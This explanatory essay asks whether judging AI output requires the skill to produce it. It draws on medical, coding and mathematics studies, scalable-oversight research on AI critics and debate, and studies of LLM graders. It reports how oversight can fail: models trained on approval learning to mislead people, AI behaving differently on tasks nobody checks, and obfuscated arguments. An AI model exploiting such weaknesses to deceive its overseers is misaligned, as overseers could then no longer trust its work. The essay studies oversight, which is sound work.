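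- David Africa reviewed the other paper, which was about adjusting a language model's personality traits by changing the numbers inside it. The agent had tried and failed to make a model behave harmfully. Africa knew that this is difficult to do at all, and suspected that the agent's small, hand-written training data were to blame.

An outsider could learn about earlier methods by reading. It is harder to learn from papers that an approach fails, because researchers often don't publish their failures, but someone with interactional expertise might have heard about those failures in conversation. These reviews therefore show that knowledge of the field helps a judge, but not that she has to have done the research herself.

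Knowing the field also helped Africa recognize a good result. The agent had trained a model on the style of harmful answers, and the model picked up the style without starting to give harmful advice. Africa considered this significant because it went against what researchers expected, and as far as he could tell nobody had published it.

Both papers were bad, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the reviewers would wrongly fault a good one. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also didn't ask outsiders to review the same papers, which would have shown how much the authors' knowledge added. AI reviewers that the agents consulted raised many of the same objections, but gave the serious ones no more weight than the trivial ones.

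People who can do the same general kind of research don't always judge it reliably. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they had been reviewed again. But many conference reviewers are inexperienced or work on other topics, so this is weak evidence about what a well-matched expert could do.

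### Developers who check agents' code

A review like Nguyen's can take days, but developers who oversee coding agents have to approve one step after another while the agent works. Mitchell and colleagues describe the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Dhanorkar and colleagues collected accounts of experienced developers who used shortcuts to keep up. These developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Gao analysed a repair to Django that passed its official test even though the command it was meant to fix still did nothing. A developer who relied on the test would have approved that repair, however well she could program.

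The accounts also describe developers as mentally distant from the code they had to review, which made even simple problems hard to find and fix. The students who wrote good programs but struggled to debug someone else's had a similar difficulty. One experienced developer relied too heavily on an agent when it wrote in a programming language new to the developer. Whether this developer can "do work of this kind" depends on whether the phrase means programming in general or programming in that language.

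These accounts are weaker evidence than the medical trials. They show how developers say they check code, but since nobody planted errors in it, they don't show how many errors the shortcuts let through. Mitchell and colleagues also cite them to argue that current AI agents undermine the people who are supposed to oversee them.

### Not seeing an error and not looking for it

Suppose the shop's engineer approves the change that deletes several years of orders. She may have lacked the skill to evaluate it because she didn't know that deletion rules exist. Or she may have had the skill but not used it, approving the change without thinking because the previous fifty were fine.

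Researchers can separate these failures by having the same people judge the same cases with and without the AI. Sánchez describes a 2026 eye-tracking study that did this with ten readers from the British breast-screening service and 60 examinations. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers caught a median of 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI's prompts.

The readers missed about 29 of every 100 such cancers even without the AI. They missed about 32 more only when they had its help, although they could evidently find these without it. Their eye movements changed only when the prompts were wrong, which suggests that the AI affected how they searched. The numbers are rough because they come from only ten readers, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

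The readers may still have been as good as before at telling cancer from healthy tissue. If an AI usually flags cancers, the absence of a flag is some evidence that a scan is normal, so a reader might want clearer signs of cancer before disagreeing. That would change her criterion rather than her d′. It would be sensible if the AI were accurate enough, but it would also make her more likely to miss the cancers that the AI misses.

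Generative skill seems to protect fairly well against missing errors. The experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice much better than the beginners, and Xu's physicians did better than laypeople. Xu's explanation is that an expert can compare the AI's reasoning with what she already knows, while someone with less experience may treat that reasoning as part of the evidence. But experience also brings knowledge and practice in judging, and neither study separates these from generative skill.

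Skill helps less when experts don't look for themselves. All ten screening readers could do the task, but they still missed cancers they would probably have found without the AI. The trial in Pakistan can't show which failure was more common among its doctors, because it had no comparison group without access to AI advice.

The two failures also need different remedies. Gaube and colleagues say that error detection depends both on how detectable the errors are and on how well the overseer can identify them. If the shop's engineer approves faulty changes because she has to review fifty before lunch, giving her fewer may help more than replacing her with a better programmer.

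### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

One way to make experts examine a case themselves is to have them write down their own answer before they see the AI's. In Xu's study, people who saw the AI's recommendation first deferred to it more. Even physicians did this, especially when the recommendation came with an explanation. Their resistance to bad advice therefore seems to depend partly on having thought about the case first.

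*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors do better when they see an AI's analysis before or after giving their own answers. The trial used 70 doctors and a specially instructed version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the analysis first scored 85% on written cases, and those who answered first and then revised their answers scored 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, doctors who saw the analysis first scored about nine points higher.

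These results are compatible with Xu's. Everett and colleagues did not plant any wrong advice, and the AI alone scored nearly 90%, so doctors who deferred to it usually did better. Answering first is meant to protect against errors when the AI is wrong, so a trial with few such cases can't show much of that benefit. The trial could still measure the extra time that answering first took, which was about a minute and a half per case among the doctors who followed the instructions.

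The AI in the trial was supposed to analyse each case independently, but doctors who answered first gave it their answers along with the case. In a sample of these cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's analysis 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A doctor might take this agreement as confirmation when the AI had partly repeated what she told it. She would do better to withhold her answer until the AI has given its own.

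The authors who reviewed the agents' papers had spent months on their own answers before they saw the AI's. This probably made them harder to mislead, but it could also have made them unfair to a different approach. Africa complained that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", though the agent had never seen that paper. He made this as a side comment and said he would leave it out of a real review.

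Only someone who can produce an answer can answer before reading the AI's. This is a practical argument for generative skill, since a person who can't diagnose a rash has no diagnosis of their own to compare with the AI's. But the method is impractical when the output takes a long time to produce. If the shop's engineer had to write every database change herself before reading the AI's version, the shop would save little time by using the AI.

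She could instead write down beforehand what the change must not affect, such as the number of orders. That takes less work than writing the change, and perhaps less skill, but none of these trials tested whether it would protect her as well as having her own answer.

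## Can tools and arguments make up for missing skill?

An overseer who can neither write a database change nor see what is wrong with one might still judge an AI's change correctly with help. Another AI could list the faults in the change, two AIs could argue about whether it is safe, or a program could test it.

### AI critics

The alignment researcher Jan Leike, like Christiano, argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that confirming a reported bug is easier than finding it. In his proposal, one AI writes a program, a second AI reports bugs in it, and a person checks those reports. The person may then be able to judge a program they couldn't have written.

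In the online shop, a critic might report that the change deletes every order attached to an older customer record. The overseer can confirm this even if she has never heard of deletion rules. She can create a customer with two records in a copy of the database, attach an order to the older one, run the change, and check whether the order is still there. But Leike admits that a critic may not find every problem. If it reports only a misspelt comment, she will confirm that fault, have it corrected, and approve a change that still deletes the orders.

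Leike also describes a way to measure whether critics help. Researchers take a real AI answer and make a second version with a flaw. They randomly show people one version or the other, with or without an AI assistant, and count how often people find the flaw. This works even on tasks that people can't judge unaided, because the researchers know what they changed. An audience member objected that an assistant might learn to recognise signs of tampering instead of the flaw, and Leike agreed that this could be a problem.

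In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, William Saunders and colleagues (2022) had people look for flaws in summaries of short texts. People who saw an AI's critiques found about 50% more. According to Leike, the critiques helped whether an AI or a person had written the summary, and also when a person had planted a subtle flaw. But counting the flaws found doesn't measure how well people tell flawed summaries from sound ones, because a list of possible faults could also make them more willing to criticise sound work.

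*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (Nat McAleese and colleagues, 2024) also counts false criticisms. The researchers trained a model called CriticGPT, partly on code in which contractors had planted bugs. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. These reviewers could already review code, so the experiment doesn't show whether people without that skill could also filter out some of a critic's mistakes.

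Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, gave difficult questions to people without the relevant knowledge and let them chat with an unreliable AI assistant. With the assistant, the participants answered more accurately than either they or the assistant did alone.

How the assistant presents its help seems to matter. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Rishub Jain, Sophie Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave AI assistance to people checking factual claims in AI output. The assistance improved their accuracy overall, but people relied on it too much when it included the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence. They relied on it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. This fits Xu's experiment on skin conditions, in which plausible explanations misled laypeople whenever the AI was wrong.

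Leike's method becomes harder to use when a person can't confirm the criticism either. A critic might support its claim about a bug with a test so complicated that the overseer can't tell whether it is valid. Leike suggests giving the overseer another assistant to check the test. This can continue through several levels, with each assistant trained on tasks that people can judge with help from the level below. He calls knowing when to trust an assistant a core open problem. He also worries that an AI might learn to recognise tasks where nobody can check its work and behave differently on them.

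### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who lacks the facts, in the hope that lying would be harder than exposing a lie. A member of Leike's audience described doing something similar with physicists. They often tell him things about quantum gravity that he doesn't really understand, so he tries to get two of them to argue with each other.

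Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The judges chose between two answers to a question about a long story they hadn't read. Two AI debaters had read it, and each defended one answer over several rounds.

| Judges | Correct with no help | Correct after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 76% |

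Guessing would be right half the time, so the judges knew little or nothing without help. Khan and colleagues also tried giving judges a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time, but this helped less than a debate. Judges of debates became more accurate when the researchers selected more persuasive debaters, which suggests that persuasive skill helped the honest side more than the dishonest one.

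The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. This gave the judge some facts she could trust, in ordinary English. An overseer in the shop would be worse off, because even if a debater quoted the deletion rule word for word, she wouldn't understand it unless she could read database code.

Other experiments suggest that debate helps more when a judge lacks facts than when a judge lacks ability. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker language models to judge stronger ones. When the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, the judge did better with debate than when answering alone. When both had the same information but the judge was less capable, the results were mixed. An overseer who can see all thirty lines of a database change but can't understand them is in the same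 position as the less capable judge.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Salman Rahman and colleagues, 2025) used disputed public questions instead of unfamiliar stories, so the judges had prior beliefs that could interfere with their judgement. People judged COVID-19 claims about 10% more accurately after hearing two AI advisers than after hearing one. The benefit was smaller for people who were initially sceptical of mainstream views.

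Debate can fail when one debater is much stronger than the other. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games in which one model tried to oversee another. They estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model were 400 points stronger on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. A player with that lead wins about ten games in eleven. They estimated that oversight would succeed about 52% of the time in the debate game and less than 15% of the time in the other three.

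Debate can fail even when the debaters are equally skilled. Suppose a dishonest debater defends a false conclusion with a hundred-step argument that has one wrong step. Her opponent may be sure that the conclusion is false without being able to say which step is wrong. The judge then sees a detailed argument and an opponent who can't find the error in it. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano (2020) called this the obfuscated arguments problem after seeing it in debates between people. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras (2025) designed new debate rules to prevent it and proved that they work under certain assumptions. Such a proof can't show whether human judges would be able to follow the debate.

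### Why persuasive AI is a problem for judges

A debate helps the judge only if being right gives a debater a bigger advantage than speaking well. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

This doesn't contradict Khan's result, because changing someone's mind or getting a donation is different from leading her to the truth. It does show how much an AI can influence someone who has only its arguments to go on. An overseer who can't check the claims herself has to go by how convincing they sound, so she may accept a well-argued false claim that checking would have exposed. With a single AI adviser, she hears no argument against the false claim. In a debate she does, unless both systems make the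 same mistake.

In earlier experiments on political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) also found that the methods that made AI more persuasive tended to make its claims less accurate. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on human approval, a common way of making them more helpful. The models became better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about a text and by 18 points on programming problems. The researchers hadn't asked the models to deceive people, but they rewarded approval, which a convincing wrong answer earns just as a right one does.

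### Tests

A test runs the code and checks the result, so the author's eloquence can't affect it. In *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, Chip Huyen recommends judging AI output by whether it works, where possible. Her example is a function that should return the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest whole number that divides both. Given 15 and 20, it should return 5. If it doesn't, people can tell the function is wrong without reading the code.

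If it does return 5, we learn much less, because a function that subtracted the smaller number from the larger would also pass this test. A second test with 15 and 25 would expose the fault, since subtraction gives 10 and the right answer is still 5, but somebody would have to choose a suitable pair. The faulty repair to Django passed its official test for a similar reason.

Some tools help choose what to test. One is Hypothesis, which the speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* maintained. Its users state a property, something that should always or never be true, and the software searches for inputs that break it. For the greatest common divisor, the property might be that the result divides both numbers and that no larger number does. The search would soon find a pair on which subtraction fails. In the shop, the property might be that every order that existed before a change still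 exists afterwards. The overseer would no longer have to invent awkward customers, but she would still have to think of the property.

Many tasks have no such property to state. Huyen gives the example of an essay, for which people would first have to agree on what "good" means.

### How a proof checker works

Testing always leaves some inputs untried. A mathematical proof covers every case, and a computer can check it if someone writes it in a sufficiently exact language. Lean is the most popular such language among mathematicians, as Taylor (2026) explains in *Lean for the working mathematician*. Its users write a theorem and then a proof in which each step must follow from definitions, axioms or theorems that Lean has already accepted. A small part of the program, called the kernel, checks every step by fixed logical rules and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

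The argument about multiples of 3 in the Seldens' experiment proved the converse of the theorem it was supposed to prove. Lean would reject it because it starts from an assumption the theorem doesn't allow. But if whoever entered the theorem had also reversed it, Lean would correctly accept the argument as a proof of the reversed statement. A reader told only that a computer had checked the proof would be no better able than the students to tell that it proved the wrong statement.

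Lean can also have bugs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language, mentions a recent one that could have let Lean accept a false proof. This is probably the smaller risk, because programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that two versions are unlikely to share a bug.

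### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in mathematics. An unreleased AI model had produced most of the work. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and warned that some results without Lean proofs could contain errors. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), citing OpenAI's notes, reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs.

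Even specialists struggled to judge the papers by reading them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, says a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. A judge who followed Christiano's advice to reject what they can't follow would have rejected this paper whether or not it was correct.

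Lee also asked ChatGPT about one of the high-profile results, and it called the result "a serious hallucination". Criticism like this is of little use to someone who can't check it, because she can't tell whether ChatGPT has caught a false proof or rejected a correct one.

The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean proofs, according to Xena. This is unsurprising, since Lean is very good at catching sign errors, but three papers are too few to prove much. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*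 (2026), he says he worries about the more than half that Lean has not checked.

### Does the formal statement match the claim?

Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena had looked at 290 theorems that came with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, which algebraists have been trying to settle since 1960, but according to Xena (quoted in theHigherGeometer, 2026), the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries.

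OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the headline result in every case. But someone who approved every paper with working Lean code would also have approved the papers whose code did not prove that result. Xena adds that AI-written Lean code needs further tests before anyone relies on it, and that nobody had yet run those tests systematically on OpenAI's release.

Software can do some of the checking. Lean has a keyword, "sorry", that lets an author leave a gap in a proof and fill it in later. A theorem may look complete but depend on another theorem that has such a gap. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents LeanTrail, a tool that traces these dependencies automatically. It treats whether a Lean statement matches the one in a math paper as a separate question, because a complete proof may still prove something weaker than the paper claims.

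*PaperFormalizer* (2026) has the paper's author answer the second question. For each theorem, the tool lists every assumption in the Lean version beside the phrase in the paper that it represents. It marks assumptions that the paper never states, because an extra assumption could make a theorem weaker than it looks. The author can check the list without reading any Lean proofs. She also knows best what she meant, but if an AI wrote the paper, there may be no person with that knowledge.

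Reading the statement is usually much less work than reading the proof. One of OpenAI's papers takes 199 pages to show that the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a certain region. Leech and colleagues report that the Lean statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function from Lean's standard library, which leaves little room for a trick. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times reports that the organisation which develops Lean ran the proof through its checker and declared "full confidence" in it. Nobody could read that proof, let alone write it, but a mathematician who knows what the hypothesis says can still check that the code states it correctly.

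### A true theorem with a faulty paper

Even when the statements match, Lean has checked only the Lean proof, and the proof in the paper may still be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The theorem in their first example is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is −1 or more. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof, which says that the expression equals (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is false, because when x is 0, the expression is 1 and the product is −1. When they asked the chatbot to turn this proof into Lean, it returned a correct proof based on the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it.

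They found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's announced solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and reaches its result differently. A mathematician who used the paper's version in her own work would be relying on an estimate that Lean never checked.

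Bastounis and colleagues don't say that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So Lean gives the overseer strong grounds to accept that the theorem is true, but she would need other grounds to publish the paper.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program can faithfully translate all mathematical prose into Lean, because prose can be ambiguous in unlimited ways. Like Wentworth's example of programs that may never halt, this argument concerns every possible text, so we can't infer from it how often a careful translation of an ordinary paper goes wrong.

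### Stating the standard

Comparing two statements is not enough if the claim leaves something out. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists. It described this as part of one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, objects that the problem's official description explicitly excludes the weak kind of existence OpenAI proved, unless the proof also establishes certain further properties. The physicists OpenAI asked to assess the proof viewed it more favourably. If the critic is right, the announcement would be misleading even if every line of the Lean code were correct. Anyone can read the exclusion, but it takes a specialist to tell whether it applies to this theorem.

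Outside mathematics, there may be no official description to compare with. *Formal Verification is Overrated* discusses a proposal that machines that make DNA should have to prove each sequence is safe for humans before making it. The proof would need a formal definition of "safe for humans", which the speaker thinks biologists are nowhere near able to write. Even if a machine proved that a sequence met some definition, the problem would only have "moved around a bit", in his words, because people would still have to decide whether the definition was any good.

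The same is true of the other aids. A critic needs to know which faults matter, and a debate needs a question that has a right answer.

| Aid | What it can replace | What the overseer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| AI critic | Searching for faults | Confirm each reported fault, and allow for those the critic missed |
| Debate | Knowing the facts | Follow both arguments without being misled by the better speaker |
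| Test suite | Working out and comparing results | Decide what the tests should cover |
| Proof checker | Checking each logical step | Make sure that the formal statement says what she thinks it says |

The overseer doesn't have to do everything in the last column herself. Mathematicians had to define the zeta function in Lean only once, and everyone who checks a theorem about it benefits. In the shop, a database specialist could write a test that counts the orders before and after every change, and a reviewer with no database skills could use it for years.

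But the specialist will have written the test with certain faults in mind. If a change keeps every order but attaches some to the wrong customers, the count stays the same and the test passes. A reviewer who sees only that the test passed has no reason to look further. Someone who knows how databases go wrong might think to compare the customers' names too. She might have learned this by writing changes, by reviewing them, or from a colleague's mistake.

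The shop could use Leike's experimental design to test how well its aids work. The specialist would plant faults in harmless copies of some changes and mix those copies with sound changes, and the shop would measure the reviewer's hit rate and false-alarm rate when she used her tools. If she caught 38 of 40 planted faults and rarely flagged a sound change, she might not need to know much about databases. But the result would apply only to the kinds of fault the specialist had thought to plant.

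## Do AI evaluators judge best what they can solve themselves?

Researchers can test whether a language model grades worse on the questions it gets wrong itself. They have the model answer a question, then grade other answers to it in a separate conversation with no record of its own attempt, and repeat this thousands of times. This is harder to test in people, because a person who has just solved a problem remembers the solution when she marks someone else's attempt, and few people would sit through enough problems to compare the two skills question by question. The studies of programmers could only correlate one overall score with another.

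The result also matters in practice because developers widely use models to grade other models' output. These graders make systematic errors, but according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluations either treat their verdicts as correct or adjust them only roughly. AI critics that help human reviewers would have the same weakness if they could find faults only in work they could do themselves.

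### How an average can hide the problem

Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 questions and grades another model's answers to all 100. It correctly grades 90% of the answers to the 60 questions it can solve, but only 55% of the answers to the other 40.

| Questions | Graded correctly without an answer key | Graded correctly with a key |
|---|---|---|
| 60 that the model can solve | 54 | 54 |
| 40 that it can't | 22 | 36 |
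| All 100 | 76 | 90 |

The overall score of 76% obscures the model's weakness on the questions it can't solve, where it does little better than a coin toss. An easier set of questions would obscure this even more. If the model could solve 90 of the 100, it would grade about 87% correctly overall without being any better at grading the ones it can't solve.

The last column shows the results if an answer key raises the model's accuracy on the 40 difficult questions to 90%. All 14 extra correct grades come from questions that the model couldn't solve. Comparing grades with and without a key therefore shows how much accuracy the model loses by not having the solution.

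### The Generative AI Paradox

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposed that AI models can create things they don't understand. It compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 sets of language tasks, such as summarising a text or continuing a conversation.

In one kind of test, two models each wrote their own answer and then tried to pick the right one from several options. On 10 of the 13 test sets, at least one of the models beat people at writing answers but did worse than people at choosing them. GPT-4 always picked the right summary when the other options were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People did about equally well in both cases.

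In the other kind, a model answered questions about something it had just written. GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spent years sketching designs for a house, and then said they had sketched only one design.

These results suggest that a language model can be good at producing answers without being good at judging them, but the comparison with people is rough. Different people wrote the human answers and chose between answers, so the study didn't measure both skills in the same person. The researchers also assumed, without testing, that people could answer questions about their own writing almost perfectly. In the image experiments, one AI system made the pictures and others answered questions about them, so the wrong answers don't show that any single system failed to understand what it had made. Both language models are also long out of date.

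### Grading with and without an answer key

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models grade answers less accurately when they can't answer the question themselves. Six models each answered 200 questions, mostly about business and finance. Analysts with finance degrees marked the answers against a human-written key, and the researchers dropped the cases where the analysts reached no verdict. Five of the models also graded the answers.

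The researchers measured agreement with the analysts using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means complete agreement. If two graders agree on 80% of answers and would have agreed on 50% by chance, their kappa is 0.6. The table shows the results for three models that had to pick the right answer from a pair.

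| Grader | Had it answered the question correctly? | No key | Its own answer as the key | Human-written key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

Without an answer key, GPT-4o and Llama graded much worse on questions they had answered wrongly. A human-written key nearly closed the gap, which suggests that they graded worse mainly because they didn't know the right answer, rather than because answers to those presumably harder questions were harder for anyone to grade.

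Even without an answer key, GPT-4o judged answers somewhat better than chance (a kappa of 0.28) on questions it had got wrong. This is evidence against the strict view that judges must be able to produce the particular answers they approve, although agreement that low would be a poor basis for approving answers.

Qwen, a much smaller model, graded badly without an answer key, even on questions it had answered correctly. It did far better when shown its own correct answer. So being able to solve a problem may not help a grader that doesn't compare its solution with the one it is grading. Doctors use the same method when they write down a diagnosis before seeing an AI's. The weakness in both cases is that a grader whose own answer is wrong may reject the right one.

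### What a key can and can't replace

A human-written answer key can make up for a large difference in ability when a model grades one answer at a time. With such a key, Qwen agreed with the analysts more closely than the more capable GPT-4o did using its own answers as the key (0.63 against 0.52). When the models chose between two answers, GPT-4o still agreed with the analysts more closely (0.64 against 0.56).

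It doesn't seem to matter much who wrote the answer key, provided it is correct. Krumdick and colleagues found no significant difference between keys written by humans and keys written by GPT-4o and checked by people. A deliberately wrong key was worse than none. Wrong keys are a practical danger, because 15 of the 40 model-written reference answers they examined from MT-Bench, a popular benchmark, were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3 because of a sign error.

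*Judging Against the Reference* (2026), which studies grading failures caused by a model's own knowledge, says that an ideal grader should follow the key it receives. In the triangle example, where the key is wrong, such a grader would reject every correct answer. Krumdick and colleagues found that models occasionally identified a wrong key and overruled it, but this requires the ability to solve the problem, which the key was supposed to make unnecessary.

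Answer keys help people as well. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the researchers graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions using the official answers and the relevant legal documents. They agreed closely (kappa 0.88), and according to the paper, the grading required no specialist legal expertise. An AI grader flagged about 97% of the answers that people considered wrong, but also about 15% of those they considered right, often because the answer, though accurate, was incomplete.

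An evaluator has less to judge for itself when the answer key contains more. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), GPT-5 graded answers to mathematics exam questions and agreed with a simple rule-based program on 99.31% of about 70,000 answers. But GPT-5 had the correct answers, so it mostly had to recognise when two answers meant the same thing, such as "35" and "the answer is 35".

Much of the work that people want judged has no answer key. A legal ruling, for example, can be sound in many ways, and a sample ruling would show only one of them. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested AI models on the qualifying exam for the Polish body that hears appeals about public contracts. Another model graded their work, and its grades differed substantially from the examining committee's.

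### Harder problems and stronger systems

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve more than 4,000 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and grade solutions to them without an answer key. The researchers rated a problem as harder the less often the models solved it.

Graders rejected a larger share of correct answers on harder problems. They tended to work out their own solution and compare it with the one they were grading, so a grader that solved the problem wrongly would reject a correct answer. On hard problems, 39% of the mistaken rejections contained an error in the grader's own solution, according to another AI model.

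How often graders caught a wrong answer depended much more on which model had written it than on how hard the problem was, which had no consistent effect. One grader, Qwen2.5-72B, caught 68% of the wrong mathematical answers from a small Llama model, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong ones made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 come from the same developer, so they may also share some blind spots, but nearly all the graders had more trouble with stronger models.

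If the online shop tested an AI reviewer on code from last year's AI, it could therefore badly overestimate how many faults the reviewer would catch in code from this year's.

Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at grading, but the strength of this relationship depended on the problem. On problems of medium difficulty, the correlation between a model's solving and grading performance was above 0.9. On hard mathematical problems, grading accuracy levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. On the other hard problems, grading accuracy barely improved with solving ability, and on hard reasoning problems it was worse than guessing.

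This doesn't fit neatly with Krumdick's results. If grading depended simply on solving, the models that solved more of the hard problems should have been better at grading answers to them, but they weren't. One possible reason is that a model may solve a problem on some attempts and not on others. If it succeeds one time in three, it will probably fail on the attempt it makes while grading. Krumdick and colleagues recorded only one attempt at each question, so they couldn't distinguish a model that always solves a problem from one that got lucky.

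### Errors shared by the grader and the graded

A grader that makes the same mistake as the author will probably approve work containing that mistake. If the AI that wrote the shop's database change ignored deletion rules, a second copy of that AI is likely to ignore them too when it reviews the change.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 37 models and nine sets of problems. Models that solved more problems also graded more accurately overall. But compared with weaker solvers, they accepted more wrong answers when grading themselves or closely related models, and slightly fewer when grading unrelated ones. The more a model's solutions resembled the grader's own, the more of its wrong answers the grader accepted.

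Overall accuracy can hide a grader's failure to catch wrong answers. If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, a grader that accepts everything is 90% accurate but useless. Lu and colleagues therefore measured how much more accurate the accepted answers were than the full set. This gain is zero for a grader that accepts everything. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when an unrelated model checked them.

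Self-checking might also add little because some models already do it while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the solutions by Qwen3 and 73% of those by DeepSeek, compared with 1–2% for two older families. Any mistakes left in the Qwen3 and DeepSeek solutions may be ones the model already missed when it checked. But counting phrases doesn't show that a model checked anything, and this explanation doesn't account for the effect of similarity between different models.

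Krumdick and colleagues also found that models accepted more wrong answers from themselves than from others, and that a human-written answer key reduced the difference. The shop could at least use an AI reviewer from a different company than its coding AI, though models trained on much the same text may still share errors.

### Is checking easier than solving for a model?

The answer depends on the task. Lu and colleagues found that graders helped most in mathematics, Sudoku and a type of logic puzzle whose solutions are quick to check. They helped less on questions about facts and specialist science, where a grader needs nearly the same knowledge as a solver. For example, a grader who doesn't know a chemical's boiling point can't tell whether an answer gives it correctly without looking it up.

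*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Three models wrote solutions to very difficult mathematics problems and then graded their own work step by step. Each model graded a larger share of the steps correctly than it had got right when writing them. The paper suggests that a grader may not need to be as capable as the best solvers to find errors reliably.

A model's grading score can exceed its solving score without any skill at telling good steps from bad. A model that approved all its own steps would get the same score on both. If only 30% of its steps were right, it could grade 70% correctly by rejecting every one. Only the hit rate and false-alarm rate together can show whether it can tell good steps from bad.

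### How far the results apply to people

Most of the graders in these experiments had only a question and an answer. A human reviewer can also run the code, look up a fact or ask a colleague, so she may be able to judge more of the work she couldn't have produced.

Models and people also find different things difficult to judge. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) compared how both judged summaries and found that, even where they agreed about quality, they differed over which summaries were hard to judge. Some were easy for people and hard for models, and features of the text partly predicted which ones. An organisation could send those cases to people.

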